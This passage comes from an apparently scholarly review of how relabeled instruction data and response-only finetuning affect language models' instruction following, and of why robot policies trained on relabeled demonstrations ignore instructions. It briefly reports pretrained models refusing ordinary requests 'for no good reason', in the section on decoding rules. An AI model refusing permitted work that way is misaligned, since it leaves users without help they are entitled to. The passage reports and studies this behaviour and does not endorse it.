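### Starting from what people ask

Relabeled instructions also differ from users' requests. To measure the difference, Nguyen and colleagues took 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets, discarded the answers and had Llama 2 70B Chat write new ones. They trained a smaller model on each set. Since the same model wrote all the answers, any difference in the results had to come from the instructions.

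Backtranslated instructions did better than those from two other automatic methods, but worse than instructions people typed into ChatGPT. The human-written instructions were, on average, almost four times as long as the backtranslated ones. When Nguyen and colleagues used only shorter human-written instructions, with about the same average length as the backtranslated ones, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

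Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, start with requests that people have made and look for texts that answer them, rather than inventing a request for each text. They collected about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines and chatbot logs. After filtering, a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with blanks, as in "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?"

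The next model matches documents to templates. It learned from examples of which documents contain enough information to fill a template's blanks and answer the resulting question. It matched the template above to a mailing-list argument about how often diabetics should floss. Another model then filled the blank with "diabetes" and copied the sentence that links the disease to gum problems and dry mouth. At least 80% of each answer has to come word for word from the document. Finally, a judge model discards pairs that score below 4 out of 5.

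This is still relabeling, because the texts existed before the instructions. As the earlier mathematics showed, imitation gives users what they want only if the relabeler describes each output as those users would have requested it. Templates from real queries bring the wording of the instructions closer to such requests.

The method produced over a billion pairs, enough to train a model from scratch. Language models normally learn first from raw documents and later from a much smaller set of instructions. Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters only on their pairs, and compared them with models trained on other versions of the same document collection. Every model in the table was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

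| Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | AlpacaEval comparisons lost to FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Documents with generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's mixture of such methods | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

MixEval consists of academic test questions with known answers, while MT-Bench-101 uses a language model to grade the answers. In a smaller comparison with 23 billion tokens, the MixEval score rose from 17.8% with the original documents to 31.7% with FineInstructions.

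In a breakdown of the MixEval results with 300 billion tokens, FineInstructions made almost no difference on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts (20.9%, against 20.4% for the original documents). On DROP, which tests answering questions about a supplied passage, it raised the score from 13.6% to 38.0%. The models seem to have become much better at using what is in the prompt, which is a modest part of following instructions, without recalling many more facts.

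The comparison with original documents warrants caution for two reasons. No model received the instruction training that normally follows pretraining, so the models trained on documents had little practice in answering requests. Some of FineInstructions' advantage might disappear if they had that practice. Its advantage in judged quality also shrank as the models got larger. At 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions still led on MixEval by 42.6% to 33.0%, but its win rate over the original documents fell to 59.0%, and it scored slightly lower than they did on MT-Bench-101.

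In Li and colleagues' work, the final judging step mattered much less than curation. Removing it raised the MixEval score from 33.0% to 33.3%. The model with judging won 61.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the version without it, but only 46.5% in the smaller comparison. Matching probably does much of the curation, because it rejects unsuitable documents before any pairs are written.

The templates come from real queries, but which ones the model sees still depends on the documents. About half of the collected queries came from Stack Exchange, a network of mostly technical forums, but at most 1% of the finished instructions did. GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions, supplied about a seventh of the queries but half of the instructions. Patel and colleagues note that complex templates are hard to match and fill. By their estimate, only 6.4% of the instructions are for tasks, such as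 writing a critique, rather than requests for information. Mathematics accounts for 0.6% and code for 0.25%.

None of the three benchmarks checks whether models follow explicit constraints. FineInstructions therefore shows that training on relabeled data with realistic questions can produce better answers than training on the same documents in other forms, but it doesn't show whether the models would keep to a word limit.

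### Requests that existing texts don't suggest

A relabeler rarely writes some kinds of requests, most obviously those for unusual formats. Li and colleagues found that their model failed when users asked for a picture made of keyboard characters, or for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Hardly any passage under a heading on a web page looks like that. Li and colleagues suggest using more web text or deliberately including more of the rare kinds of text. More text will help with formats that exist somewhere on the web, but a relabeler can't write instructions for a format that nobody has used.

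Relabeling is also unlikely to produce prohibitions, because every text leaves out almost everything and a relabeler has no reason to single out one omission. If an article about coffee never mentions caffeine, the relabeled instruction probably won't mention it either. When the word "caffeine" does appear in a relabeled instruction, the text is nearly always about caffeine. A model trained on such pairs could learn to associate the word with the topic, and then respond to "don't mention caffeine" by mentioning it.

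A program could add prohibitions by listing things a text lacks, but most of these would teach a model nothing. For example, telling a model not to mention walruses doesn't help if it would never have mentioned them. The useful examples are texts that lack something most similar texts contain, such as a long article without commas. Qi and colleagues' program builds its keyword and punctuation constraints from items present in the answer, and doesn't look for such texts.

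Requests that should be refused are even harder to cover by relabeling. A relabeler writes a request that an existing text fulfills, so a web page with instructions for a dangerous procedure becomes an example of complying with a dangerous request. Filtering can remove such pairs, and Patel and colleagues discarded harmful queries before making their templates, but this leaves the model with no example of how to respond to such a request. Their pipeline also produces no pair when a document doesn't fit a template, so the model gets no example of how to respond to a question that has no answer.

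Li and colleagues' model nevertheless tended to respond cautiously to 30 sensitive prompts, and sometimes refused. When asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it declined and suggested earplugs. The researchers had not deliberately included refusals in the seed data or the web pairs. But they had added a sentence to each training example to mark its source, and the model's answers tended to be safer when they prompted it with the sentence used for the seed data. This suggests that some of the caution came from human-written answers to real requests, though 30 prompts are too few to establish it.

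## How much of the gain comes from pairing instructions with outputs?

Training on relabeled pairs shows a model many outputs of a certain kind, such as clear explanations, along with the instruction that goes with each one. If the model then answers requests better, the improvement might come from the outputs alone. Li and colleagues' results with instruction backtranslation don't rule this out.

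Several experiments on language models remove or spoil the instructions and measure the effect. Most use ordinary instruction data, where people or models wrote the answers in response to the instructions.

### Answers without questions

*Response tuning* means finetuning a language model on responses with the instructions removed. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tried it on two pretrained models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and the open model OLMo-7B. They used the 1,030 answers in LIMA, the hand-picked dataset from the previous section. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises

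−log p(response | instruction)

whereas response tuning minimises

−log p(response | empty text)

This can teach a model what answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request, because the training data contain no requests.

Hewitt and colleagues then gave the models ordinary requests. A language model compared their answers with those of the same models trained on full instruction-output pairs, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that including the instructions in training had added nothing.

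| Model | Win rate before finetuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

The markers that open the user's and assistant's turns might have hinted at the task, but Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of comparisons with meaningless markers. About a tenth of the LIMA answers begin by restating the question, which puts part of the instruction back into the data. After GPT-4 removed these openings, OLMo-7B won 43.3% of comparisons.

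*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found much the same with four newer models and three datasets. Three students rated the models' answers to 805 requests. They judged 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers acceptable after it was trained only on the answers from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instruction-answer pairs, compared with 99% after training on the pairs and about 5% before any finetuning. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B trained on Dolly, where 16% of answers were unacceptable after training on answers alone and 3% after training on pairs.

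One of their smaller experiments resembles instruction backtranslation, but without generating instructions for the text. They had GPT-4o tidy 1,000 news passages and make the tone friendlier, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. When asked how to make a French omelette, the model gave a short, sensible recipe. GPT-4 rated its answers to a range of requests 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the original pretrained model and 3.88 for one trained on LIMA's instruction-output pairs. So training on text that wasn't written as answers can get a pretrained model to answer questions, although GPT-4o had given this text an assistant's tone.

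### What the pretrained model already contains

In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a pretrained model given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue the text with "Give me a recipe for cake" instead of answering.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 98% to another request like this, 1.9% to a tiramisu recipe and 0.1% to a curry recipe. It almost never answers, but it already gives the right recipe 19 times the probability of the wrong one. If response tuning makes every recipe a thousand times as probable relative to other requests, the tiramisu recipe rises to 91% and the curry recipe to 5%. The ratio between the recipes is still 19 to 1. In the earlier formula, training changed *p(y)*, how common answers are, but not *q(x|y)*, the link between answers and instructions.

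Hewitt and colleagues tested whether pretrained models already link instructions to their answers. Using pairs from Alpaca, they measured how often a model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to another, randomly chosen instruction. Guessing would score 50%. Training on LIMA's pairs did not improve the models' scores. Llama-2-7B scored 80.4% before any finetuning and 77.4% after, while OLMo-7B scored 74.5% before and 74.3% after.

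These percentages probably understate that ability, because long answers are less probable than short ones whatever the instruction, so a short wrong answer can score higher than a long right one. But the test is also easy in that the answer to a random other instruction is usually about another subject, so a model can do well without using details such as a word limit.

### Poems, chess and three rules

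The training answers don't even have to resemble the ones users want. Hewitt and colleagues finetuned the same models on narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title, and again compared them with models trained on LIMA's pairs.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
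| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained on mathematics problems answered similar problems in the style of its training data. It answered most other requests in ordinary prose, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the mathematics solutions do. The models trained on chess games, with two players' ratings as the input, were the exception and answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the opening easy to learn as a fixed response.

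They also got Llama-2-7B to answer requests without training it at all. At each step, they multiplied the model's probability for each possible next token by *e*<sup>score</sup>, where three rules set the score:

- The score for ending the answer starts at zero and rises with length. After 100 tokens, it multiplies the probability of stopping by about 400.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed adjustment. For example, "I" and "should" become much less likely, because the pretrained model often used such words to refuse requests for no good reason.
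- A token that the answer already contains has its score lowered by 1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth relative to other tokens.

None of the three rules specifies which answer suits which request. With all three, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the version trained on instruction-output pairs. Removing the first rule reduced this to 10.4%, the second to 16.3%, and the third to 14.3%.

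A win rate of 24% is well below the 50% that would mean equality, and these answers are often poor. When asked how US states got their names, one model finetuned on a narrow task wrongly answered that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The experiments show that it is easy to get a pretrained model to attempt an answer, though not necessarily a good one.

### Missing and scrambled instructions

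Earlier experiments removed most of the meaning from the instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on 756 language tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each task came with a written definition, which they reduced to a list of the permitted labels for classification tasks and deleted for writing tasks. The model scored almost as well as one trained on the full definitions.

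They also replaced the worked examples in each prompt with misleading ones, whose answers were the right type but wrong. This made almost no difference when the model had 50 or fewer training items per task, but correct examples worked slightly better at 200.

On the classification tasks, the untrained model scored about 13%. Training on one item per task raised this to 43%, about what picking a permitted label at random scored (42.6%). Most of the improvement came from learning to answer with a permitted label, which the model did 27% of the time before training and 97% after.

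However, the models trained on stripped definitions also received stripped definitions in the test. The result therefore shows that a model can do most of these tasks without reading the definition, since the task is often clear from the material to be classified, but not that a trained model ignores a definition it receives. To test that separately, Kung and Peng removed the definitions given to Alpaca-7B, a model already finetuned on varied requests. Its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on writing tasks and from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification tasks.

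Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, used newer models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and deleted, replaced, misspelled or shuffled words in the training instructions. When they shuffled all the words in every training instruction, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 on a set of reasoning tasks and 58.0 on school mathematics, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after training on intact instructions. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

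This is weaker evidence against pairing than it looks. The same model scored 65.8 and 55.8 without any finetuning, so training on these pairs hadn't helped with either test in the first place. Shuffled words can also still reveal the task, and the texts that the instructions referred to were intact. Pretrained models can extract meaning from much more garbled text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), they answered about 40% of questions correctly when the questions were rewritten into text that looks like gibberish, roughly half their accuracy on the normal wording.

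### The cost of leaving the instructions out

The instructions matter more when requests are precise. An and colleagues tested their models on InFoBench, a set of 500 requests that a grader can split into separate requirements. The table gives the share of requirements each model met. All the finetuned models used data from Alpaca.

| Model | No finetuning | Answers only | Instructions and answers |
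|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |

Training on answers alone, called response tuning, produces 80–90% of the improvement, but the remaining errors may matter more to users with detailed requests. Llama 3.1 8B missed 31% of requirements after response tuning and 23% after training on instruction-answer pairs, so leaving out the instructions increased its errors by about a third. At these rates, if the model met each requirement independently, it would meet all five requirements in a request 16% of the time after response tuning and 27% after training on pairs.

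In one example, the user asked for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The model trained on pairs did this, but the response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. Judges who compare overall quality could easily overlook such an error. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites similar results from mathematics, where models may solve a problem but break the rules for presenting the answer.

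The tiramisu example suggests why the details of an instruction are harder to follow. Given a request for tiramisu, a pretrained model assigns a much higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a curry recipe, but it may assign similar probabilities to two tiramisu recipes when only one stays under the requested length. Response tuning preserves both the large difference and the small one.

Pham and colleagues' experiment with corrupted instructions fits this explanation. When the correct and corrupted instructions differed in a single constraint, their starting model often failed to favour the correct one. Ordinary training on relabeled pairs made it much more sensitive to the difference. This is better evidence than any of the win rates that relabeled instructions can teach a model something, although the sensitivity may not carry over to what the model writes.

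Refusals also depend on pairing, though how much varies by model. An and colleagues trained models on 1,000 answers from Alpaca and 500 refusals, again without the requests, then tested them on unsafe requests. Gemma 2 9B refused 88%, close to the 92% it reached when trained on pairs. Mistral 7B refused only 49%, compared with 89% with pairs, and Gemma 2 2B refused 45%, compared with 90%. Many of the refusals used in training mention what they decline to do, such as harming animals, so they reveal part of the missing request. Still, an engineer could add refusals to relabeled web text, which contains few, and some models would apply them to suitable requests.

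### Would larger datasets change the result?

LIMA's 1,030 pairs may be too few to show what pairing can teach. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), small, carefully selected datasets improved models' scores on knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on IFEval's checkable constraints. Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor An and colleagues tested response tuning on IFEval, so its effect on those constraints is unknown.

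*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information it takes to get a given score from a model. It counts the bits in the shortest program found that adapts the model, including any compressed training examples or new weights inside the program. The best IFEval score from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B was 68.5%, which took about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. A short prompt with a few examples brought only a modest improvement. After the developers' finetuning and reinforcement learning, about 10,000 bits were enough to get close to the model's best score.

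Three megabytes is tiny compared with the 24 terabytes of text used in pretraining, so pretraining seems to provide most of what a model needs to follow these constraints. But three megabytes is far more than a general hint to answer politely and then stop would require. Some of the drop to 10,000 bits may also come from the developers' training data, which included constraints like those in IFEval.

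Reinforcement learning can raise compliance further. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), a program checked each answer against the instruction's constraints and rewarded the model for meeting them. This brought most IFEval categories above 90%. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of the training hurt the overall score most, while leaving out constraints on letter case or format barely affected it. So practice with some constraints sometimes transfers to others. Because the reward depended on whether the answer met the instruction, the model could also learn from mismatches, which relabeled pairs don't contain.

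### Did pretraining supply the pairs?

If a model's pretraining data contained instructions with answers, response tuning might only bring back what the model learned from them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately added instruction data. An and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, and their response-tuned version won 37% of comparisons, somewhat less than the 43.7% that Hewitt and colleagues found.

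These results make it unlikely that the effect depends on deliberately added pairs. It could still depend on naturally occurring ones, since ordinary web text includes forums where people ask and answer questions. An and colleagues suggest that models learn to process instructions from such pages. If so, pairing could be essential, but most of it would happen before finetuning.

Old books and newspapers contain questions with answers but no modern chatbot conversations, and two projects have trained models on them. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters, pretrained on English text from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its developers finetuned it for conversation on instruction–response pairs extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, then trained it on a language model's judgements of its answers. Luo, Shinnick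 and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe a smaller model, which they finetuned on responses restricted to the vocabulary of historical sources. Both projects used instructions, so they don't show whether answers alone would have been enough. But talkie's developers also released a model pretrained on the modern web, with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Finetuning both models on the same answers, without instructions, would show how much the resulting ability to follow instructions depends on the modern web.

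At the other extreme, Patel and colleagues' models learned only from relabeled pairs. Response tuning can't explain their ability to answer questions, because they had no earlier pretraining. A billion relabeled pairs can evidently teach a model the link between requests and answers. But when a pretrained model gets 42,000 pairs, a higher win rate could come almost entirely from the outputs. To find out, researchers would need to train a second model on the same outputs without the instructions, then compare the two on requests with checkable details.

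### Starting without a pretrained link

A model with no pretraining that was trained only on outputs would have nothing to connect a request to an answer. Even with the instructions, a modest number of pairs may not be enough. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on 37,000 examples starting from random weights instead of the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, their best IFEval score was 26.6%, about what Mistral 7B scored before any instruction training. In *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025), models with 14 million parameters trained on about 100 million tokens of text and then on instructions with answers. The researchers concluded that this was too little pretraining for the models to learn to follow instructions. The models' answers got noticeably worse when a question had no close match in the finetuning data.

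A robot policy that starts from random weights is in the same position. If it trained on recordings without instructions, it would learn to fetch cups and plates about as often as they appear in the recordings, and the word "cup" would have no effect on its movements, or an arbitrary one. In the tiramisu example, this would be like starting with the right and wrong recipes equally likely. Making both more common can't improve that ratio. The policy has to learn the link between words and movements entirely from the pairs, so any luck, mislabeling or gaps in them directly affect what it learns.

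Many current robot models fall between these cases. They start from networks pretrained on images and text, which already connect the word "cup" with pictures of cups. They still have to learn from robot data to connect the word with the movements that bring a gripper to the cup. The failures of π0.5 on new tasks in familiar scenes suggest that this connection can remain weak.

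## Why do some models trained on relabeled demonstrations ignore the instruction?

A model can ignore its instructions without increasing its training loss if the scene already reveals the task. Suppose a robot learns from 300 recordings made in three kitchens, and a relabeler has described every recording correctly. The table shows two versions of this dataset.

| Kitchen | One task per kitchen | Two tasks per kitchen |
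|---|---|---|
| Blue | Fetch the cup (100 recordings) | Fetch the cup (50), fetch the plate (50) |
| Green | Open the fridge (100) | Open the fridge (50), open the oven (50) |
| White | Wipe the table (100) | Wipe the table (50), wipe the sink (50) |

In the first version, a blue kitchen always means the cup. A model that never reads the instruction can therefore predict the recorded movements as well as one that does. The earlier formula for imitation gives the same result. With *s* for the scene, *a* for the action and *l* for the instruction, it becomes

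p(a | s, l) = p(a | s) · q(l | s, a) / p(l | s)

Each kitchen has only one instruction, so *q(l|s,a)* and *p(l|s)* are both 1, and *p(a|s,l)* equals *p(a|s)*.

The two models differ only when a user in the blue kitchen asks for the plate. The model that ignores the instruction fetches the cup. No recording shows the plate being fetched in that kitchen, so the other model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from other kitchens and from pretraining.

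In the second version, a model that predicts the task from the kitchen alone can do no better than give each task a probability of 50%. Its loss, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the recorded task, is then one bit per recording. A model that uses the instruction can avoid this loss, so training favours using it. Ignoring the instruction adds less loss when one task dominates, falling to an average of 0.29 bits per recording with 95 recordings of the cup and five of the plate.

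Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, state the general limit:

I(l; a | s) ≤ H(l | s)

The left side is the information the instruction adds about the action once the scene is known, which is also the penalty for ignoring the instruction. The right side is how uncertain someone who sees only the scene would be about the instruction. This uncertainty is zero bits in the first version of the dataset, and adding a thousand more kitchens with one task each would not change that. In the second version, it is one bit.

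### Training robots without any instructions

Vision-language-action models learn from recordings paired with instructions. Writing free-form instructions for robot recordings afterwards goes back to Lynch and Sermanet. Their simulated room allowed 18 kinds of task with the same objects, so seeing the room wasn't enough to predict what the operator was about to do.

Many later datasets have less variety. According to Lian and colleagues, operators typically repeat one task in a fixed scene. To see how much the instructions mattered, the researchers trained a model with the instructions hidden and compared its success rate with a normally trained model's. Most of their tests came from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

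| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |

LIBERO-Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. Without instructions, the model did about as well there as it would by picking a task at random.

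The evidence is weaker for two larger collections of real robot recordings. A model trained on them without instructions had a prediction loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. The first loss is about 60% higher, so the instructions helped to predict the movements, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model trained with them succeeded 55% of the time. Models trained on those collections evidently use the instruction to some extent.

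Models that answer questions about pictures have a similar problem. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that these models tend to neglect the picture, whereas models that act tend to neglect the instruction. The kitchen argument may explain both. If nearly every banana in the training pictures is yellow, a model can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture.

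### Changing the instruction or leaving it out

Fang and colleagues tested models that had received instructions throughout training. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, uses "counterfactual instructions", which are new requests in familiar scenes. The robot model OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%, sticking to the old task even more often than π0.5 did. It touched the requested object in only 4.7% of trials, so clumsy handling can't explain most of its failures.

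When given no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, and π0.5 succeeded 51.7% of the time. Both fell to about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task.

In another test, Fang and colleagues kept the counterfactual instructions but removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do some of the tasks they had been failing, but had gone for the familiar object instead. But in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot kept reaching for a bottle of salad dressing after the experimenters had taken it away, and closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

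Some parts of an instruction have more effect than others. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) changed one part at a time and kept the scene the same. The model π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks, 29.3% when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and none of the 260 trials when it named a different destination.

*LA4VLA* (2026) shows why a model can seem to understand instructions that it barely uses. A robot model moved in clearly different directions when given opposite instructions, each with its usual image. Without the images, the movements were no longer clearly different, so much of the information that seemed to come from the words had come from the images.

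### Adding the instructions that nobody gave

The kitchen example suggests a remedy, which is to give each scene several instructions that require different movements. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, do this without making new recordings. For a wheeled robot, their method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model watches each recording and writes instructions that the robot's path would satisfy. This is ordinary relabeling.
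2. A program divides the path into simple moves, such as "turn left" and "go forward". A small policy learns to carry out these moves from the camera image.
3. At points between moves, the vision-language model suggests something else the robot could have done. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the suggestion might be to turn left toward a door.
4. The small policy generates the first few movements of that alternative. The image, the new instruction and the new movements become a training example.

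The third step alone would not be enough, because the model needs an example of different movements in the same situation. If the data paired "go to the door" with the recorded turn into the hallway, the model would learn that the instruction makes no difference.

Glossop and colleagues trained one model on the relabeled recordings alone and an otherwise identical model on the same recordings plus 86,000 counterfactual examples. They also applied the method to a robot arm, where the comparison model used the task labels that came with the dataset. These are the successes on physical robots:

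| Test | Without counterfactual examples | With counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |
| Robot arm, only the needed objects present | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Robot arm, other objects present | 19 of 60 | 32 of 60 |

The figures are sums of the published results for individual tasks. The paper's own summary differs slightly, with a 27-point gain in navigation and 35 successes in the last cell.

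The arm's results fit the explanation well. The extra examples barely mattered when the scene contained only the needed objects. When there was a choice, the comparison model followed the instruction to put a mushroom on a plate in eight of ten trials, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth. A robot that favoured the plate whatever the instruction would get the same score.

The navigation model trained without counterfactual examples did follow some instructions. It went to the requested side of a pillar in all ten trials, while the model trained with counterfactual examples did so in only two. But on the other 25 instructions, the model trained with counterfactual examples succeeded about five times as often.

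### Exaggerating what the instruction changes

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the trained model unchanged. Counterfactual Action Guidance computes two movements at each step, one with the instruction and one without it, and combines them:

movement = without instruction + ω × (with instruction − without instruction)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 10 cm left, toward a familiar cup, without an instruction. Given "Fetch the plate", it would move only 2 cm left, a shift of 8 cm to the right. Multiplying that shift by an ω of 1.5 makes it 12 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right, toward the plate. Eysenbach and colleagues used a similar correction, dividing a policy given the outcome by one that isn't.

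The movement without an instruction can come from the same model or from a second model trained only on images. The table shows average results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| Guidance | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Same model, instruction removed | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Second model, trained without instructions | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

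With the second model, π0.5 completed the old task 25 percentage points less often, but completed the requested task only 8.5 points more often. Guidance also needs an existing difference between the two movements to enlarge. OpenVLA-OFT, which responded least to its instructions, rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The benefit also varies by scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) includes results for π0.5 on a single request, to put a Coke can on a plate, in three scenes. Guidance with a second model raised its success from 6% to 18% in one scene and from 0% to 14% in another, but left it at 34% in the third.

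A few demonstrations of the new tasks can help more than guidance. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one familiar task per scene and up to two of each alternative task. They then had a physical robot attempt each of four alternative tasks ten times.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
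| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Following the recommendation in the kitchen argument, these demonstrations penalize the robot for ignoring the instruction. But they also teach it how to perform the new tasks, so not all of the gain comes from using the instruction.

### A model can read the instruction and still not follow it

Having several tasks per scene may make a model use its instructions without making it understand them. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 75 tasks in only six starting scenes, with up to 16 in one scene. The uncertainty about the task given the scene, *H(l|s)*, is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO.

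The models trained on it did use the instruction. Guo and colleagues scored how often a robot went for the right object, place or action, whether or not it completed the movement. π0.5 averaged 55.7% when given instructions and 12.3% when the instructions were empty.

But the models often treated the instruction as the name of a memorised movement. On requests about spatial relations, such as which object is to the left of another, π0.5 scored 99.1% with the training layout and 45.5% after the experimenters swapped the objects' positions. An earlier model, π0, dropped from 98.2% to zero. π0.5's score also fell from 100% to 32.4% when it had to identify objects from new combinations of familiar words for colour, size and shape.

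A network that understands the scene better doesn't necessarily make the robot follow instructions better. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in one scene. The pretrained network inside π0.5 answered two correctly, and a newer one, Qwen3-VL, answered 19. But a robot model built on Qwen3-VL still scored only 6.3% when objects changed places. Guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's movements with and without an instruction, lowered π0.5's score even on familiar tasks, from 93.6% to 55.9% at a scale of 1.2. Guo and colleagues suggest that with so many possible tasks, the movement without an instruction is little more than a guess, so the difference is mostly noise.

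Models also often fail to follow instructions that change partway through a task. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on LIBERO-Goal, where success requires reading the instruction. All three completed more than 90% of ordinary tasks, but when the instruction changed while the robot was moving, they completed the new task only 25% to 40% of the time. In the training data, the instruction is useful mainly at the start. Once the gripper is near the oven, for example, its position reveals the task, so a model can predict the remaining actions almost as well without the instruction. Adding examples in which the robot switches tasks raised success by about 10 percentage points in simulation.

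Adding alternatives to a large dataset can also have little effect. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on five new tasks in familiar scenes. Its success rate on these tasks rose from 0% to 28% when the training mixture included one original task, but only to 4% when it included all 40. They call this dilution. In the kitchen example, adding hundreds of recordings from kitchens with one task each would similarly lower the average penalty for ignoring the instruction.

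### Is relabeling to blame?

Imitation training uses the scene, the instruction and the movements, but not whether the instruction was given before the movements or added afterwards by a relabeler. Two datasets with the same combinations of the three therefore train the same model, so relabeling can make a model ignore instructions only by changing which combinations the dataset contains.

Instructions given in advance don't prevent the problem. Chen and colleagues blame the usual way of collecting demonstrations, in which researchers choose a set of tasks and record each one separately. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces the problem to a lack of variety within the datasets that researchers pool and to large differences between them. A model can then recognise which dataset a scene resembles and do what robots usually did there.

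There is also evidence that models trained on relabeled data can follow unusual instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data cover many tasks, and annotators described segments of the recordings afterwards. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, which also reversed a recorded task, worked well only when a second model also generated pictures of the intended result.

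π0.7 differs from its predecessors in too many ways for this to show that variety was the cause. A more controlled test supports that explanation. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. However, that test measured success on new tasks, not whether the robot obeyed instructions that went against its habits.

Lynch and Sermanet compared models trained on two kinds of relabeled data. A model trained on separate demonstrations of the 18 test tasks succeeded 20.0% of the time, and one trained on an equal amount of free play succeeded 47.1%. People wrote the instructions for both kinds of recording afterwards, so relabeling can't explain the difference. But the advantage of the model trained on play may have little to do with how well it used the instruction, because it also learned from goal images, and play shows more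 ways to move between tasks and recover from mistakes.

Relabeling can still contribute to this problem in two ways. First, relabeled instructions can be wrong, which makes them less useful for predicting movements. Human judges found only about 60% of Glossop and colleagues' relabeled instructions fully correct. Second, a relabeler can only describe what people chose to do, which often depends on what they saw. If operators wash every dirty cup and put away every clean one, the cup's appearance predicts the instruction perfectly. A researcher who gives instructions in advance can break this link by choosing them at random.

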